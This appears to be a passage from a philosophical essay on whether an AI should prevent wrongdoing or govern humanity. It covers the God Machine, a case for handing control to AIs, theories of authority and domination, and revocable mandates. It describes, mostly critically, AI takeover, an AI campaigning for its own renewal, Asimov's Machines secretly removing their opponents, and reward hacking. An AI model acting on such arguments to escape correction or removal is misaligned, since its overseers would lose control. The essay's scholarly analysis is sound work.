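Harris objected that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, such as petty theft and tax evasion, and that some acts are so horrific that it is better if nobody learns from them. They quote Ivan in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who has just described how two parents tortured their small daughter. He has been told that people need such things to know good and evil, and he asks why they should know them "when it costs so much".

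Harris also compared living under the machine to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu think it is more like living under laws, which limit people's freedom without making them slaves. They concede that the machine is more restrictive, because people can break laws but cannot evade the machine. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the wider debate, reports their earlier argument, from 2012, that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss of freedom.

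The God Machine may differ from law more than they allow. Some people, such as those who hid runaway slaves, have broken laws for good reasons, and their disobedience helped show that the laws were wrong. Nobody could disobey the God Machine to show that it had classified an act wrongly.

This made Harris's question about who would regulate, challenge or review the machine particularly important. Persson and Savulescu replied that a democratically elected assembly should review the machine regularly. Its members would decide borderline cases, and if people began to commit some permitted wrong much more often, the case for blocking it would grow stronger. But some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people who have not consented, would always be blocked, and others would always be permitted. If the members were about to reclassify any of these acts, the machine would stop them. Persson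 and Savulescu accepted that this limits democracy, and cited Hitler's rise to power as an example of the terrible mistakes democracies can make.

Some constitutions also put certain principles beyond amendment. Germany's bars any amendment that would affect the protection of human dignity, but a politician can still argue for such an amendment, and a court would have to strike it down in public. Under the God Machine, the politician would no longer want to propose it.

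A permanent list also preserves any mistake in it. Suppose a flood engineer can save a town of thousands only by opening a sluice that will drown three people on a farm. Someone who thinks the engineer should open it would want an exception to the ban on killing innocent people, but the assembly could never grant one.

Harris adds that any machine able to make such moral distinctions would have to think for itself, and might reason its way to doing something monstrous. For example, it might decide that beauty and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and so make all future children blind and incapable of sexual pleasure.

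Persson and Savulescu find it puzzling that people who are comfortable with an all-knowing God are uncomfortable with the machine. God would see into every mind too, yet nobody complains that he violates their privacy, and unlike the machine he allows people to torture children. But believers have reasons to trust God that don't depend on his preventing crime. They think he is perfectly good and that nobody could take control of him.

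### Whether blocking intentions makes sense

In *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, Young (2020) questions whether the idea is intelligible. On established views, what a person intends depends on what he wants and believes. If the man with the poison still wants his brother dead, still believes the poison would kill him, and has no new reason to hold back, it is hard to explain why he would not intend to use it. The machine could also remove his desire, but that would change much more about him than one decision.

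The objection is weaker if the machine intervenes only once, because people often forget what they meant to do, or lose their nerve, while still wanting the same thing. Lasting hatred is a harder case because the machine might have to make the man forget his plan every morning for years, and he might start to wonder why he never acts on it.

Young points out that if the machine waited until the last moment, a victim who knew about it would have no reason to be afraid, and might feel much as people do on a rollercoaster. But the brother would also learn that the other man wanted to murder him, which would probably damage their relationship.

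Young also argues that nobody could deserve praise for refraining from atrocities, because everyone would know that such acts were impossible. Frankfurt's example does not fully answer this, since it works best if the woman doesn't know about the mechanism in her brain. And because people would not notice the machine's interventions, a man who put down the poison could not tell whether his conscience or the machine had stopped him. Most of us would lose little by this, since we don't expect credit for not committing murder. But a soldier who refused an order to shoot prisoners would have done something admirable, and under the God Machine neither he nor anyone else could be sure that the choice was his own.

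### Little Alex

Alex, the narrator of Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, enjoys beating and raping people until the state conditions him to feel sick at the thought of violence. Michael Hauskeller uses him to ask whether it is bad for people to lose the ability to do wrong. The streets are safer, but many readers feel that something terrible has happened to Alex.

Hauskeller (2017), in *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?*, defends preferring a world where people commit evil acts to one without any moral evil. He admits that this sounds strange, since it seems to imply that the bad can sometimes be better than the good.

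Danaher (2018), in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom*, replies that Hauskeller wrongly assumes that moral freedom is good in itself. Danaher thinks it is more likely an "axiological catalyst", something that affects the value of other things. Help is better when it is given freely than when it is forced, and freely chosen cruelty is worse than accidental harm. If that is right, Alex's freedom made his violence worse, so his violence gives us no reason to preserve that freedom. The God Machine might reduce the value of people's good acts if it made those unfree too, but it does not interfere with them.

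Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, identifies a similar gap in Harris's argument. Even if the freedom to fall is valuable, Harris still has to explain why it is more valuable than people behaving well. I think he has not explained why this would be true of the freedom to murder. Some of the horror of Alex's treatment comes from its side effects and the officials who run it, which raises a different objection.

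### Power over people it never stops

Sparrow argues that the God Machine would make even a saint unfree, though it would never need to change a saint's decisions. He borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a slave has a kind master who never interferes with him. The slave is still not free, because his master could interfere whenever he wanted. Being subject to such a power is called domination, even if the power is never used. The machine's techniques for preventing murder could control any other decision just as easily, so Sparrow concludes that it takes away people's freedom altogether, and not only their freedom to do wrong.

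Persson and Savulescu could say the same about the police, who are also strong enough to oppress people who never break the law. Pettit answers that a state need not dominate its citizens if they control it. The elected assembly might provide some of that control, but the permanent lists weaken it because they require a machine that can change the minds of the people who are supposed to control the machine.

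Sparrow also rejects the comparison between altering people's minds and educating them. A teacher who tells a child not to hit others must be ready to say why, and the child may answer back and occasionally be right. Someone who alters the child's brain treats her as an object, and only has to ask whether the method works. Sparrow thinks this difference matters even if both methods leave the child's brain in the same state.

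Sparrow also sees a practical difficulty. If people are too selfish to deal with climate change, it is unclear why anyone should trust them to use a mind-altering technology well. An authoritarian government would probably find it easier to make people docile than to make them good. A country with strong democratic institutions and citizens who respect one another's rights might use the technology safely, but Sparrow thinks it probably wouldn't need to. This last claim is optimistic, since some countries with good institutions still have very high emissions.

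Sparrow thinks climate change comes mainly from inequality and from institutions that reward selfish, short-term behaviour, and that changing these would do more than any drug. The example of the wood-burning street partly supports his view, since a fine would work there without changing the families' characters.

### The machine and the environment

Persson, Savulescu and their critics argued mostly about murder and torture. This report extends their God Machine thought experiment to protecting the environment, a use they did not propose, and the conclusions here are not theirs.

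The God Machine would prevent some environmental crimes, for example by changing the mind of a man about to tip cyanide into a reservoir. But most environmental damage comes from individually minor acts, such as heating a house, eating beef or flying to a beach. At one death per 7,309 tonnes of carbon dioxide, an average American's lifetime emissions cause only about a sixth of a death. Those emissions result from many thousands of decisions, so the God Machine could monitor them all without blocking any.

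A lot of environmental damage doesn't involve a decision. A family that puts off insulating its loft for three winters never decides to waste heat, so an AI that only blocks decisions wouldn't prevent the waste.

A few people do make decisions with very grave consequences. By the same estimate, a coal plant that emits five million tonnes a year causes almost 700 deaths for every year it runs. If the machine judged decisions by the expected number of deaths, it would leave travellers alone and stop an energy minister about to approve such a plant. That seems fairer than grounding the travellers. But the minister is not much like a murderer, because the plant may also power hospitals and factories in a poor country, and thoughtful people could disagree about whether to build it. By changing her mind, the machine would decide the country's energy policy without anyone knowing, including the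 minister, whereas citizens of a Green Leviathan could at least read its laws.

To reduce everyday emissions, the machine would have to block minor wrongs too, and then most of Persson and Savulescu's replies to Harris would fail. People could no longer learn from committing minor wrongs. It would be much harder to deny that people were slaves if a machine controlled when they could drive, what they could eat and how warm their bedrooms could be. And the horror of the prevented acts could no longer justify the loss of freedom, because everyday acts such as taking a hot bath are not horrific.

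The machine would be easier to defend if it corrected only people who asked it to. Thomas Douglas, replying to Harris in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, suggests that giving someone a powerful new desire to donate to charity might reduce her freedom, but that reducing her temptation to act against her own sincere judgement need not. Sparrow also accepts that people may alter their own motives. A man who thinks he should stop flying but keeps booking flights might ask the machine for help, though a machine limited to such requests would not change the behaviour of people who fly without regret.

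### False alarms

Even a very accurate machine that blocked only grave wrongs would stop many innocent people. Suppose that on a given day one person in a million is about to commit such a wrong. In a population of 8 billion, that is 8,000 people. Suppose also that the machine stops nearly all of them and mistakes only one in every 100,000 innocent people for a wrongdoer. It would still stop about 80,000 innocent people that day, or ten for every wrongdoer, because there are so many more innocent people than wrongdoers.

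| Chance of stopping an innocent person | Innocent people stopped | Wrongdoers as a share of everyone stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 99% |

If the machine had a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly stopping each person on any given day, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly stop about a quarter of people at least once in an 80-year life.

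The harm done by mistakenly removing a harmless intention depends on what follows. If a novelist forgets a fictional murder she was planning and has to think of another, saving one life would easily justify ten such losses. But a patient may die if the surgeon loses the intention to operate just after making the first cut.

The police also make mistakes, but people they wrongly arrest know it and can complain, and their complaints help show how often it happens. The novelist would never know that the machine had stopped her. The assembly could not find the mistake by inspecting the machine's records, because they would list her as a murderer it had stopped in time.

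A lower threshold would make false alarms much more common. If the machine checked a hundred everyday decisions per person each day and wrongly blocked one innocent decision in 100,000, it would make about 8 million mistakes a day. Its judgements would also be much harder, since whether a flight is wrong may depend on the traveller's reasons. And each correct intervention would achieve far less, because the machine would have to stop roughly 3,700 long flights, rather than one poisoner, to save a life.

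## Whether better judgement gives an AI the right to rule

Suppose an AI hardly ever made a mistake in judging what people should do. Some people think it should then go well beyond stopping the worst crimes and make most of humanity's important decisions.

### The case for a handoff

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for handing control to AIs that keep thinking about morality and change their values when they find better arguments. Matthew Adelstein wrote the essay under that pen name while he was a visiting scholar at Forethought. He argues that AIs that only copied today's values could make our moral mistakes permanent.

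He expects such AIs to outdo people in virtue, competence and speed. Evolution shaped human character without regard to morality, but developers can aim directly for compassion and honesty in AIs. AIs may also be clever enough to solve problems that people would get wrong, such as how to divide the resources of space. If technology advances very fast, some decisions may be needed sooner than any human could make them.

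To show what is at stake, he ranks three kinds of future:

- In an optimal world, the right moral values guide how everything is used.
- In a compromise world, AIs follow a bargain among reasonable moral theories. They might act like a parliament in which a theory that 30% of people would accept after reflection holds 30% of the seats.
- In an unguided world, nobody steers by any moral theory or compromise, much as now.

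He guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than 10% of the value of a compromise. On those figures, carrying on as we are would lose more than 99% of the possible value. He thinks a good handoff would probably bring the optimal world if moral realism is true, and the compromise world if it isn't. The gaps are wide largely because he counts the happiness of enormous numbers of digital minds that could one day live across the universe. Someone who sees no moral reason to create happy minds might think the gaps are much smaller.

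He would hand over only to AIs that meet six conditions:

- Alignment: there is strong evidence that they are not secretly scheming.
- Philosophical aptitude: they want to find moral truths, and sometimes reach views that people don't hold.
- No lock-in: they remain willing to revise their values.
- Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- Intelligence: they are far better than people at the decisions they take over.
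- Testing: they have already made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company.

The essay opens with lines from "The Evitable Conflict", a 1950 story by Isaac Asimov in which Machines run the world economy. One character finds this horrible, and another answers "Perhaps how wonderful!", because humanity can now avoid all conflict. But in the story, the Machines have also been making small, deliberate errors that remove their human opponents from their positions, and they don't tell anyone where they are taking humanity, because knowing might make people unhappy.

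### Whether a handoff would disenfranchise people

Bentham's Bulldog has several replies to the charge that a handoff would take away people's say in their own future. He thinks nearly all future minds will be digital, so keeping humans in charge could leave far more beings without a say. The handoff could happen by giving digital minds political rights and letting them outvote us. Humans could also keep the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. He also suggests that the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them, since nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a vote on how to treat it.

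Bentham's Bulldog generously offers to leave humans the solar system, including the Earth. He accepts that serious moral errors might continue here, and thinks that good values everywhere else would justify this. Someone who wants an AI to protect the Earth's climate and species cannot make the same offer, because it would leave the Earth under human control. They also can't claim, as he does, that billions of beings would benefit for every human who lost a vote, because that ratio depends on counting beings in distant galaxies.

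The proposal about voting has a different weakness, because digital minds would rule through their numbers rather than their better judgement. If they can be happy or miserable, they may well deserve votes, but a foolish digital mind would deserve one as much as a wise one.

One reader commented on Forethought's website that people might notice no difference between a single enlightened AI despot and a republic in which 99% of the voters were digital. The response in another comment was that a single person's influence is already close to zero in any large democracy. But human voters can still remove a government if enough of them agree, which they could not do as 1% of the electorate even if they were unanimous.

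### Raz's test of authority

Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting an amateur veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. Carlsen would certainly play worse with the veto. But if an amateur is playing a friend, Carlsen has no right to move her pieces for her, even though she would win more often. His judgement is a good reason to ask his advice, but any authority to make her moves would have to come from something else.

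The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) makes a similar distinction. A doctor's diagnosis gives you a reason to believe something, whereas a legitimate speed limit gives you a duty to do something, even on a road where you would have chosen a different limit. An AI that ruled people would need the second kind of authority.

The political scientist Robert Dahl opposed rule by the wise, arguing in part that no group of people has shown the necessary knowledge and virtue. Rost (2026) points out in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that a superintelligent AI might have the knowledge, so opponents of AI rule need an argument that doesn't depend on human failings.

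The most promising argument that better judgement gives a right to rule comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting your will to someone else's. His main answer, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is legitimate if following its directives would help you act on the reasons you already have better than you would by relying on your own judgement.

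Suppose a farmer wants a good wheat crop but doesn't want fertiliser to kill the fish in the lake downstream. On her own, she chooses the right amount of fertiliser for 12 of her 20 fields. An AI gets 19 right. If she obeys it only when she agrees with it, she will still get 12 right, because she will do what she would have done anyway. To benefit from its better judgement, she has to let its directive replace her own weighing of the reasons. Raz thinks legitimate directives replace people's own weighing of the reasons in this way.

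The reasons don't have to be selfish. The farmer has reason not to kill other people's fish, whether or not she cares. The family that flies to the beach and the country that loses by cutting its emissions also have reasons to avoid harming strangers. An AI could therefore pass Raz's test even with people who don't want its help. It would do best on technical questions and where people mainly need someone to coordinate them, as on the wood-burning street.

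### Where an AI would fail Raz's test

Raz adds an independence condition, which requires that getting the answer right on the matter in question be more important than deciding for yourself. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates it with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about inflatable toys loses nothing by leaving the decision to the board. If the decision were an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might fail the condition even if it chose well.

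Most people have little reason to insist on making decisions about fertiliser themselves, as with the inflatable toys. They have much more reason to decide for themselves whether to have a third child, even if an AI could calculate the child's emissions exactly. Many environmental decisions fall in between. A fishing village may have to choose between a smaller catch and a different way of life, and the villagers might reasonably want to make that choice themselves even if an AI would choose better. The case for leaving it to them is weaker if their catch is wiping out another village's fish. Placani doubts that people can always compare the value of a better decision with the value of making it themselves, because there may be no common scale. If there isn't one, a more intelligent AI couldn't make the comparison either.

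It may also be valuable for a whole people to decide for itself. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain their authority. If that is right, an AI could make better laws than a parliament and still lack a source of authority that the parliament has.

People must also be able to know that an authority is legitimate. The farmer can count dead fish and compare her lake with the next one. But suppose an AI runs the world's climate policy for thirty years and warming stops at 2.1°C. People would need a model to judge whether they would have done worse without the AI, and the best model would probably be the AI's own. Rost adds that a much more capable AI could influence the measures people use to judge it.

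Moral questions are even harder. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, though he thinks AIs could become good at them. An AI might therefore have authority over how much fertiliser to use, but not over whether the valley should stay farmland or return to marsh.

### Estlund's objection

The philosopher David Estlund thinks that even proven expertise is not enough to give someone the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines answering an expert who claims that right with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund doesn't deny that some people know more about politics and morality than others, but he thinks power over people needs a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. A qualified view can be mistaken, but it can't be crazy or vicious.

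To order the cull on the island with the goats and the rare shrub, an AI would need the islanders to accept that it was a better moral judge than they were. Someone who thinks only creatures with feelings matter could reasonably reject a judge that put a shrub above 2,000 goats. So the AI would fail Estlund's test even if it were right about the shrub. A vote would pass more easily. Estlund thinks democratic procedures do somewhat better than chance, and people can accept this without agreeing on who among them is wise.

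Whether an AI could meet Estlund's requirement depends largely on who counts as qualified. If an AI had predicted fish stocks correctly for forty years, a minister who rejected its forecast for no reason would look more like someone who denies arithmetic than a reasonable dissenter. This suggests that an AI could meet the requirement on some factual questions. The requirement seems harder to meet on the question of the goats, where the people who disagree include the philosophers who have thought hardest about it.

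A more awkward objection is that Estlund's requirement may fail its own test. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it plausible that democratic participation matters only for its results. Someone who holds that view has no reason to accept the requirement. Estlund must either treat that person as unqualified, which seems harsh, or admit that a qualified person rejects the requirement.

The objection also allows an AI to use some force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being justified in coercing people is different from being able to impose duties on them by giving orders. If an AI stopped a factory from poisoning a town, it might be doing only what any bystander with the means should do. Its intervention would not oblige the factory's workers to obey it about anything else.

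Estlund allows for authority without actual consent in an emergency. In his example, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash, and the passenger refuses. Estlund thinks the passenger still has a duty to obey, because it is wrong to refuse. An AI directing the evacuation of a flooded city could have authority on the same basis. But the flight attendant's authority ends soon after the crash, while climate change will last for centuries.

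### Domination by a friendly AI

Philip Pettit's example of the slave with the kind master rests on his definition of domination, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests and opinions of the people it affects. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) repeats Pettit's example of someone who heaps praise on a belligerent partner to avoid an outburst. The partner may never have to act, because the threat of his temper is enough.

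In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies this to AI. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow answers that the pets of kind owners are still pets. A government's power is compatible with freedom only if it has to justify itself to citizens, who can overthrow it as a last resort. A superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to overthrow it, so only its own wishes would protect us. Sparrow thinks that for us to be free, it would have to be unable to act against our interests, and doubts that anyone could build in such a limit.

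He also expects people to start pandering to it, as dogs do to their owners. Under an environmental AI, a family might insulate its loft mainly to keep the AI's favour. The insulation would save as much carbon as if the family had chosen it freely, but the family would be living more like the anxious partner than like citizens.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would give us reason to wish that God did not exist, because God could interfere with anyone and nobody could overthrow him. Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI* reports Luck's conclusion that a loss of freedom need not be what makes a super-AI bad if it would seek to "optimise our freedom", leaving us as much as possible while keeping the ability to interfere for the right reasons. Sparrow could accept that God would dominate us too. In any case, people can choose whether to build the AI, but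 not whether God exists.

Hamilton also discusses a paper by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that rule by algorithm could reduce domination under the right conditions, because an algorithm has no will of its own and leaves less to the discretion of officials who may be proud, biased or hungry. This is a fair point about a program that calculates fishing quotas by a published formula, but it applies much less well to the morally reflective AI. An AI that revises its values whenever it finds a better argument has something very like a will. That openness is attractive in a philosopher, but it would also make the AI's rule less predictable.

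People on low islands are already subject to other people's power, because large emitters can make their homes uninhabitable without asking them. This may not be domination in Pettit's sense, since the emitters mostly don't intend the harm, but it leaves the islanders just as helpless. They might prefer one friendly AI master to two hundred careless governments. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes domination from incapacitation (losing the power to build a decent life) and disenfranchisement (humanity's loss of influence over where civilisation goes). An AI ruler could save the islanders from incapacitation while subjecting everyone to domination and disenfranchisement.

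### Whether people could take the power back

The natural reply to Sparrow is to limit the AI's power and make it revocable. Rost examines such an arrangement. In it, a superintelligent AI has authority over one defined area, and human institutions keep authority over everything else. Those institutions can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it.

Central banks show how such limits can work. Most voters cannot judge an interest rate decision, but the bank publishes its minutes, its governor answers questions from legislators, and politicians choose the next governor. If one check is weak, the others may still work. Rost argues that with an AI far more capable than its overseers, all the checks would fail together, because each depends on people being able to tell whether the AI is doing well.

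Rome appointed dictators for emergencies, for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. If he had tried to keep power, he could not have beaten all of Rome by himself, and he would have had to live among the people whose trust he had betrayed. A superintelligence might have neither reason to step down.

Suppose an AI runs a continent's electricity grid to keep emissions within a limit, and voters may dismiss it every five years. After twenty years, the last engineers who could balance the grid by hand have retired. Voters can still legally dismiss the AI, but doing so would now cause blackouts, so a voter who dislikes it may sensibly vote to keep it, even though it has done nothing to resist removal. If it also campaigned for its own renewal, it would probably be more persuasive than anyone campaigning against it.

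An environmental mandate would also be especially hard to contain. Rost describes three ways an AI's powers could grow: legislatures give it more power because it does well, a crisis pushes it beyond the limits of its authority, or the boundaries of its task are unclear. Nearly everything people do emits some carbon, so an AI in charge of emissions could find a reason to involve itself in housing, diet, trade and how many children people have.

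Some of this is preventable. A human crew could stay on at the grid and run it without the AI for a week each year, and people who do not depend on the AI could measure its results. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* recommends keeping human decision-making institutions in place during a handoff, because the AIs may decide to hand power back. These precautions cost money and give up some of the AI's advantage, so governments might be tempted to drop them.

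Even so, a superintelligent AI that obeyed a vote to dismiss it would be accepting a limit it could break. Sparrow would say that people still depended on its permission. But citizens of a democracy already depend in this way on their army, which could seize power and usually doesn't. They are fairly safe because a coup needs thousands of people to go along with it, and many would refuse. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) makes a similar case for dividing power over AI. It credits the survival of the United States to checks and balances, not to the wisdom of its presidents, and concludes that nobody, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. Several AIs that answered to different institutions, with none able to rule alone, would come closer to meeting Pettit's standard than a single AI that was merely kind. They would also be less able to impose a single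 plan for the planet.

### Colonial rule and humanitarian intervention

People have often claimed the right to rule others for their own good. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, made an exception to his own principle of liberty. He wrote that despotism is "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided that it aims at their improvement and achieves it. He thought the principle did not apply until people could improve through free and equal discussion.

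Someone might compare humanity's position under a superintelligence to the one Mill thought Indians were in under the British, but his exception for British rule would not apply by his own test, because people can improve through discussion. They banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer after scientists explained the danger, and an AI that could explain things better would make discussion more useful.

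The colonial "civilising mission" shows the danger of letting rulers judge whether their own rule benefits the people they govern. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers promised to care for the moral and material well-being of Africans. King Leopold II of Belgium used the same language while his agents in the Congo forced villagers to collect rubber, and killed and mutilated many of them. Leopold profited from this and reported on its success, and his subjects could not remove him. An AI might have no wish to profit, but if it also assessed its own results and nobody could dismiss it, its subjects would have no better protection than the Congolese had.

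The most important difference is that colonial rulers' claims to superiority were false, whereas an AI's might be true. Whether this matters depends on what was wrong with colonial rule. The philosopher A. John Simmons imagines a state that annexes part of its neighbour and then governs the people there justly. Many people feel the annexation is still wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who think urgent moral ends can justify a state without consent reply that this feeling comes from real annexations, which have brought injustice and violence. Anna Stilz explains it differently. She thinks institutions should reflect the judgements and priorities of the people who live under them, because otherwise large parts of life can come to seem hostile and beyond their grasp. Even under a perfect AI, herders who watched it turn their pastures back into healthy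 forest might feel that they were living in someone else's country.

In 1960 the UN General Assembly took a view closer to Stilz's, declaring that a people's lack of political or educational preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence.

Humanitarian intervention is a better precedent because it protects people from others. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in late 1978 and overthrew the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had caused well over a million deaths. Few people now wish Vietnam had stayed out, although it acted largely to stop attacks on its own territory and kept troops in Cambodia for ten years. In 2001 an international commission proposed conditions for such interventions, including very serious harm, right intention, last resort, proportionate means, a reasonable chance of success and proper authority, preferably from the UN Security Council.

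An AI that acted for islands threatened by rising seas could meet several of these conditions, particularly if the islanders had asked for help. It would struggle to show that it was acting as a last resort while treaties, carbon charges and cheaper clean energy remained untried or half tried. It is also hard to keep an intervention to its original purpose. In 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, but the campaign ended with the fall of the government, and years of civil war followed. The UN did better in East Timor, which it administered from 1999 and handed over to an independent government in 2002. There it had a defined task and a date for leaving, both of which would be much harder to set for an AI in charge of the climate.

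### What consent could establish

If people consented to being ruled by an AI, that would answer many of these objections. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked people in eleven countries about replacing some members of their parliament with an AI. About 51% of Europeans were in favour, as were 75% of people in China, while 60% of Americans and 69% of Britons were against. The survey was done before ChatGPT was released, and the proposal would have given an AI only some of the seats. More recent studies found that people were wary of AI moral advisers and of assistants that act on their own, but those studies concern much smaller decisions.

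A survey showing that some people like an idea is a reason to discuss it or try it out, but it doesn't give anyone authority. People who say yes to a researcher haven't been told the terms or which AI would govern them, and they may be thinking mainly of their dislike for their present government. A fair referendum would do more to give an AI authority, because even people who voted against it might then have the same reason to accept the result as they have to accept other laws.

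People might also seem to consent by carrying on with their lives under the AI. John Locke thought that living in a country could count as tacit consent to its government. David Hume objected that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship by others consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. Simmons holds that silence counts as consent only if everyone understands what it means, knows how to refuse, and wouldn't suffer too much for refusing. People can sometimes emigrate to escape a government they dislike, but they couldn't if an AI governed the whole Earth.

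Express consent has limits too. Locke thought that people could not give a ruler the power to destroy or enslave them. People alive today also cannot consent for those born in 2090, who would inherit both the AI and the climate. A vote in each generation would give those people a say, but only if they could still manage without the AI after voting no.

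## Whether the corrector could be trusted to be right and well-meaning

Suppose a country votes to let an AI manage its rivers, and the AI orders the demolition of every dam. Even with the voters' consent, the order might be a bad one, for any of three reasons:

- Wrong goals. The developers rewarded the AI for making rivers flow as they did in 1850, and that has become all it wants. It knows that towns will flood and doesn't care.
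- Wrong beliefs. The AI wants what the voters want, and expects the salmon to come back. They don't, because the sea has become too warm for them.
- Capture. The company that owns the AI also sells gas turbines, and has quietly adjusted it to exaggerate the damage that dams do.

The voters would see the same order in each case, and probably the same persuasive report about salmon. More intelligence would help correct wrong beliefs, but it might make the other two failures worse, since an AI with bad goals would pursue them more effectively and a captured AI would be more useful to its owner. Some philosophers, though, think enough intelligence would bring good goals with it.

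### Whether intelligence brings good goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent AI would not necessarily be well-meaning. His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent could be as clever or as stupid as you like and still have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people.

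Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* examines two arguments against the thesis. The first is that moral reasoning depends on the same abilities as other reasoning. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon point out that humans can ask whether their goals make sense, so a superintelligence should be able to do the same and see that making paperclips isn't worthwhile. Peter Railton adds evidence from psychopaths, who have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. He suggests that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to ethical considerations may depend on each other. If so, it would be hard to remove a very intelligent system's responsiveness to ethics without damaging its responsiveness to facts.

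Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without wanting to act on them. It could also reconsider its goal, but if that goal were to make paperclips, it would have a reason to keep it, because changing it would lead to fewer paperclips.

People sometimes change what they most deeply want, so one might ask why an AI wouldn't. Dung suggests that the human counterpart of a final goal may be a basic drive, such as the drive to eat, which nobody reasons themselves out of. (Hunger strikers act against that drive, but they still feel hungry.) Dung also suggests that AIs may differ from us, because training sets their goals by a process separate from their reasoning.

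This is a stronger reply to the claim that a superintelligence *must* be moral than to Railton's claim about what usually develops along with intelligence. The orthogonality thesis cannot settle whether Railton is right, because that depends on how particular systems learn.

Olle Häggström's argument, the second that Dung examines, combines three views: that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence could know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. Philosophers call the first view moral realism and the last moral internalism. Together the views seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act rightly. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the nature of morality, 65% accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism. But Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism,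 so fewer people may hold both views than these figures suggest.

Dung objects that internalism concerns what counts as a moral judgement. A strict internalist can accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent advice and feel no pull to follow it, but would say that when she calls something wrong, she isn't sincerely judging it wrong. Likewise, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it hadn't meant what it said, which Dung calls "not comforting".

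Dung finds a further reason for doubt in how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to do whatever earns the most reward, and can become very good at earning rewards that make no sense. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing the game. An AI rewarded for low readings on pollution monitors might likewise learn to pursue low readings rather than less pollution. Dung leaves open whether a system trained on just any reward could acquire the wide range of abilities a superintelligence needs, and whether the reasoning applies to systems trained in other ways.

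None of this shows that bad goals are likely, but it means that an AI's skill at moral argument is weak evidence of its motives. That is presumably why Bentham's Bulldog listed alignment and philosophical aptitude as separate conditions for a handoff. Dung adds in a footnote that a perfectly moral superintelligence might cause our extinction if that were morally good, and that we probably ought not to resist it in that case. This possibility is a little less remote than it sounds if the AI is devoted to the good of the planet, given what Aiken took the land ethic to require.

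### How sure the AI would have to be

How much risk of error people should accept depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose the AI has a chance *p* of being right. Compared with leaving things alone, acting brings a gain *B* if the AI is right and a harm *H* if it is wrong. The average result of acting is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*).

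| Cost of a mistake, compared with the gain from being right | Chance of being right must exceed |
|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 0.2 |
| The same | 0.5 |
| 9 times as large | 0.9 |
| 99 times as large | 0.99 |

If removing the dams would bring $1 billion of benefits but a mistake would cost $9 billion, the AI should act only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. If people can undo most of the damage, so that a mistake costs only $1 billion, the threshold falls to 50%.

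All three kinds of failure lower *p*. If the AI is 95% likely to have good goals, 95% likely to have true beliefs and 95% likely to be free of capture, and these are independent, the chance that nothing has gone wrong is about 86%, which is too low to justify demolishing the dams. The AI cannot do this calculation reliably for itself. If its goal is to restore the rivers of 1850, it will count the demolition as a success even while the towns flood. Its own estimate of *p* therefore leaves out the chance that its goals are wrong, which someone else has to estimate.

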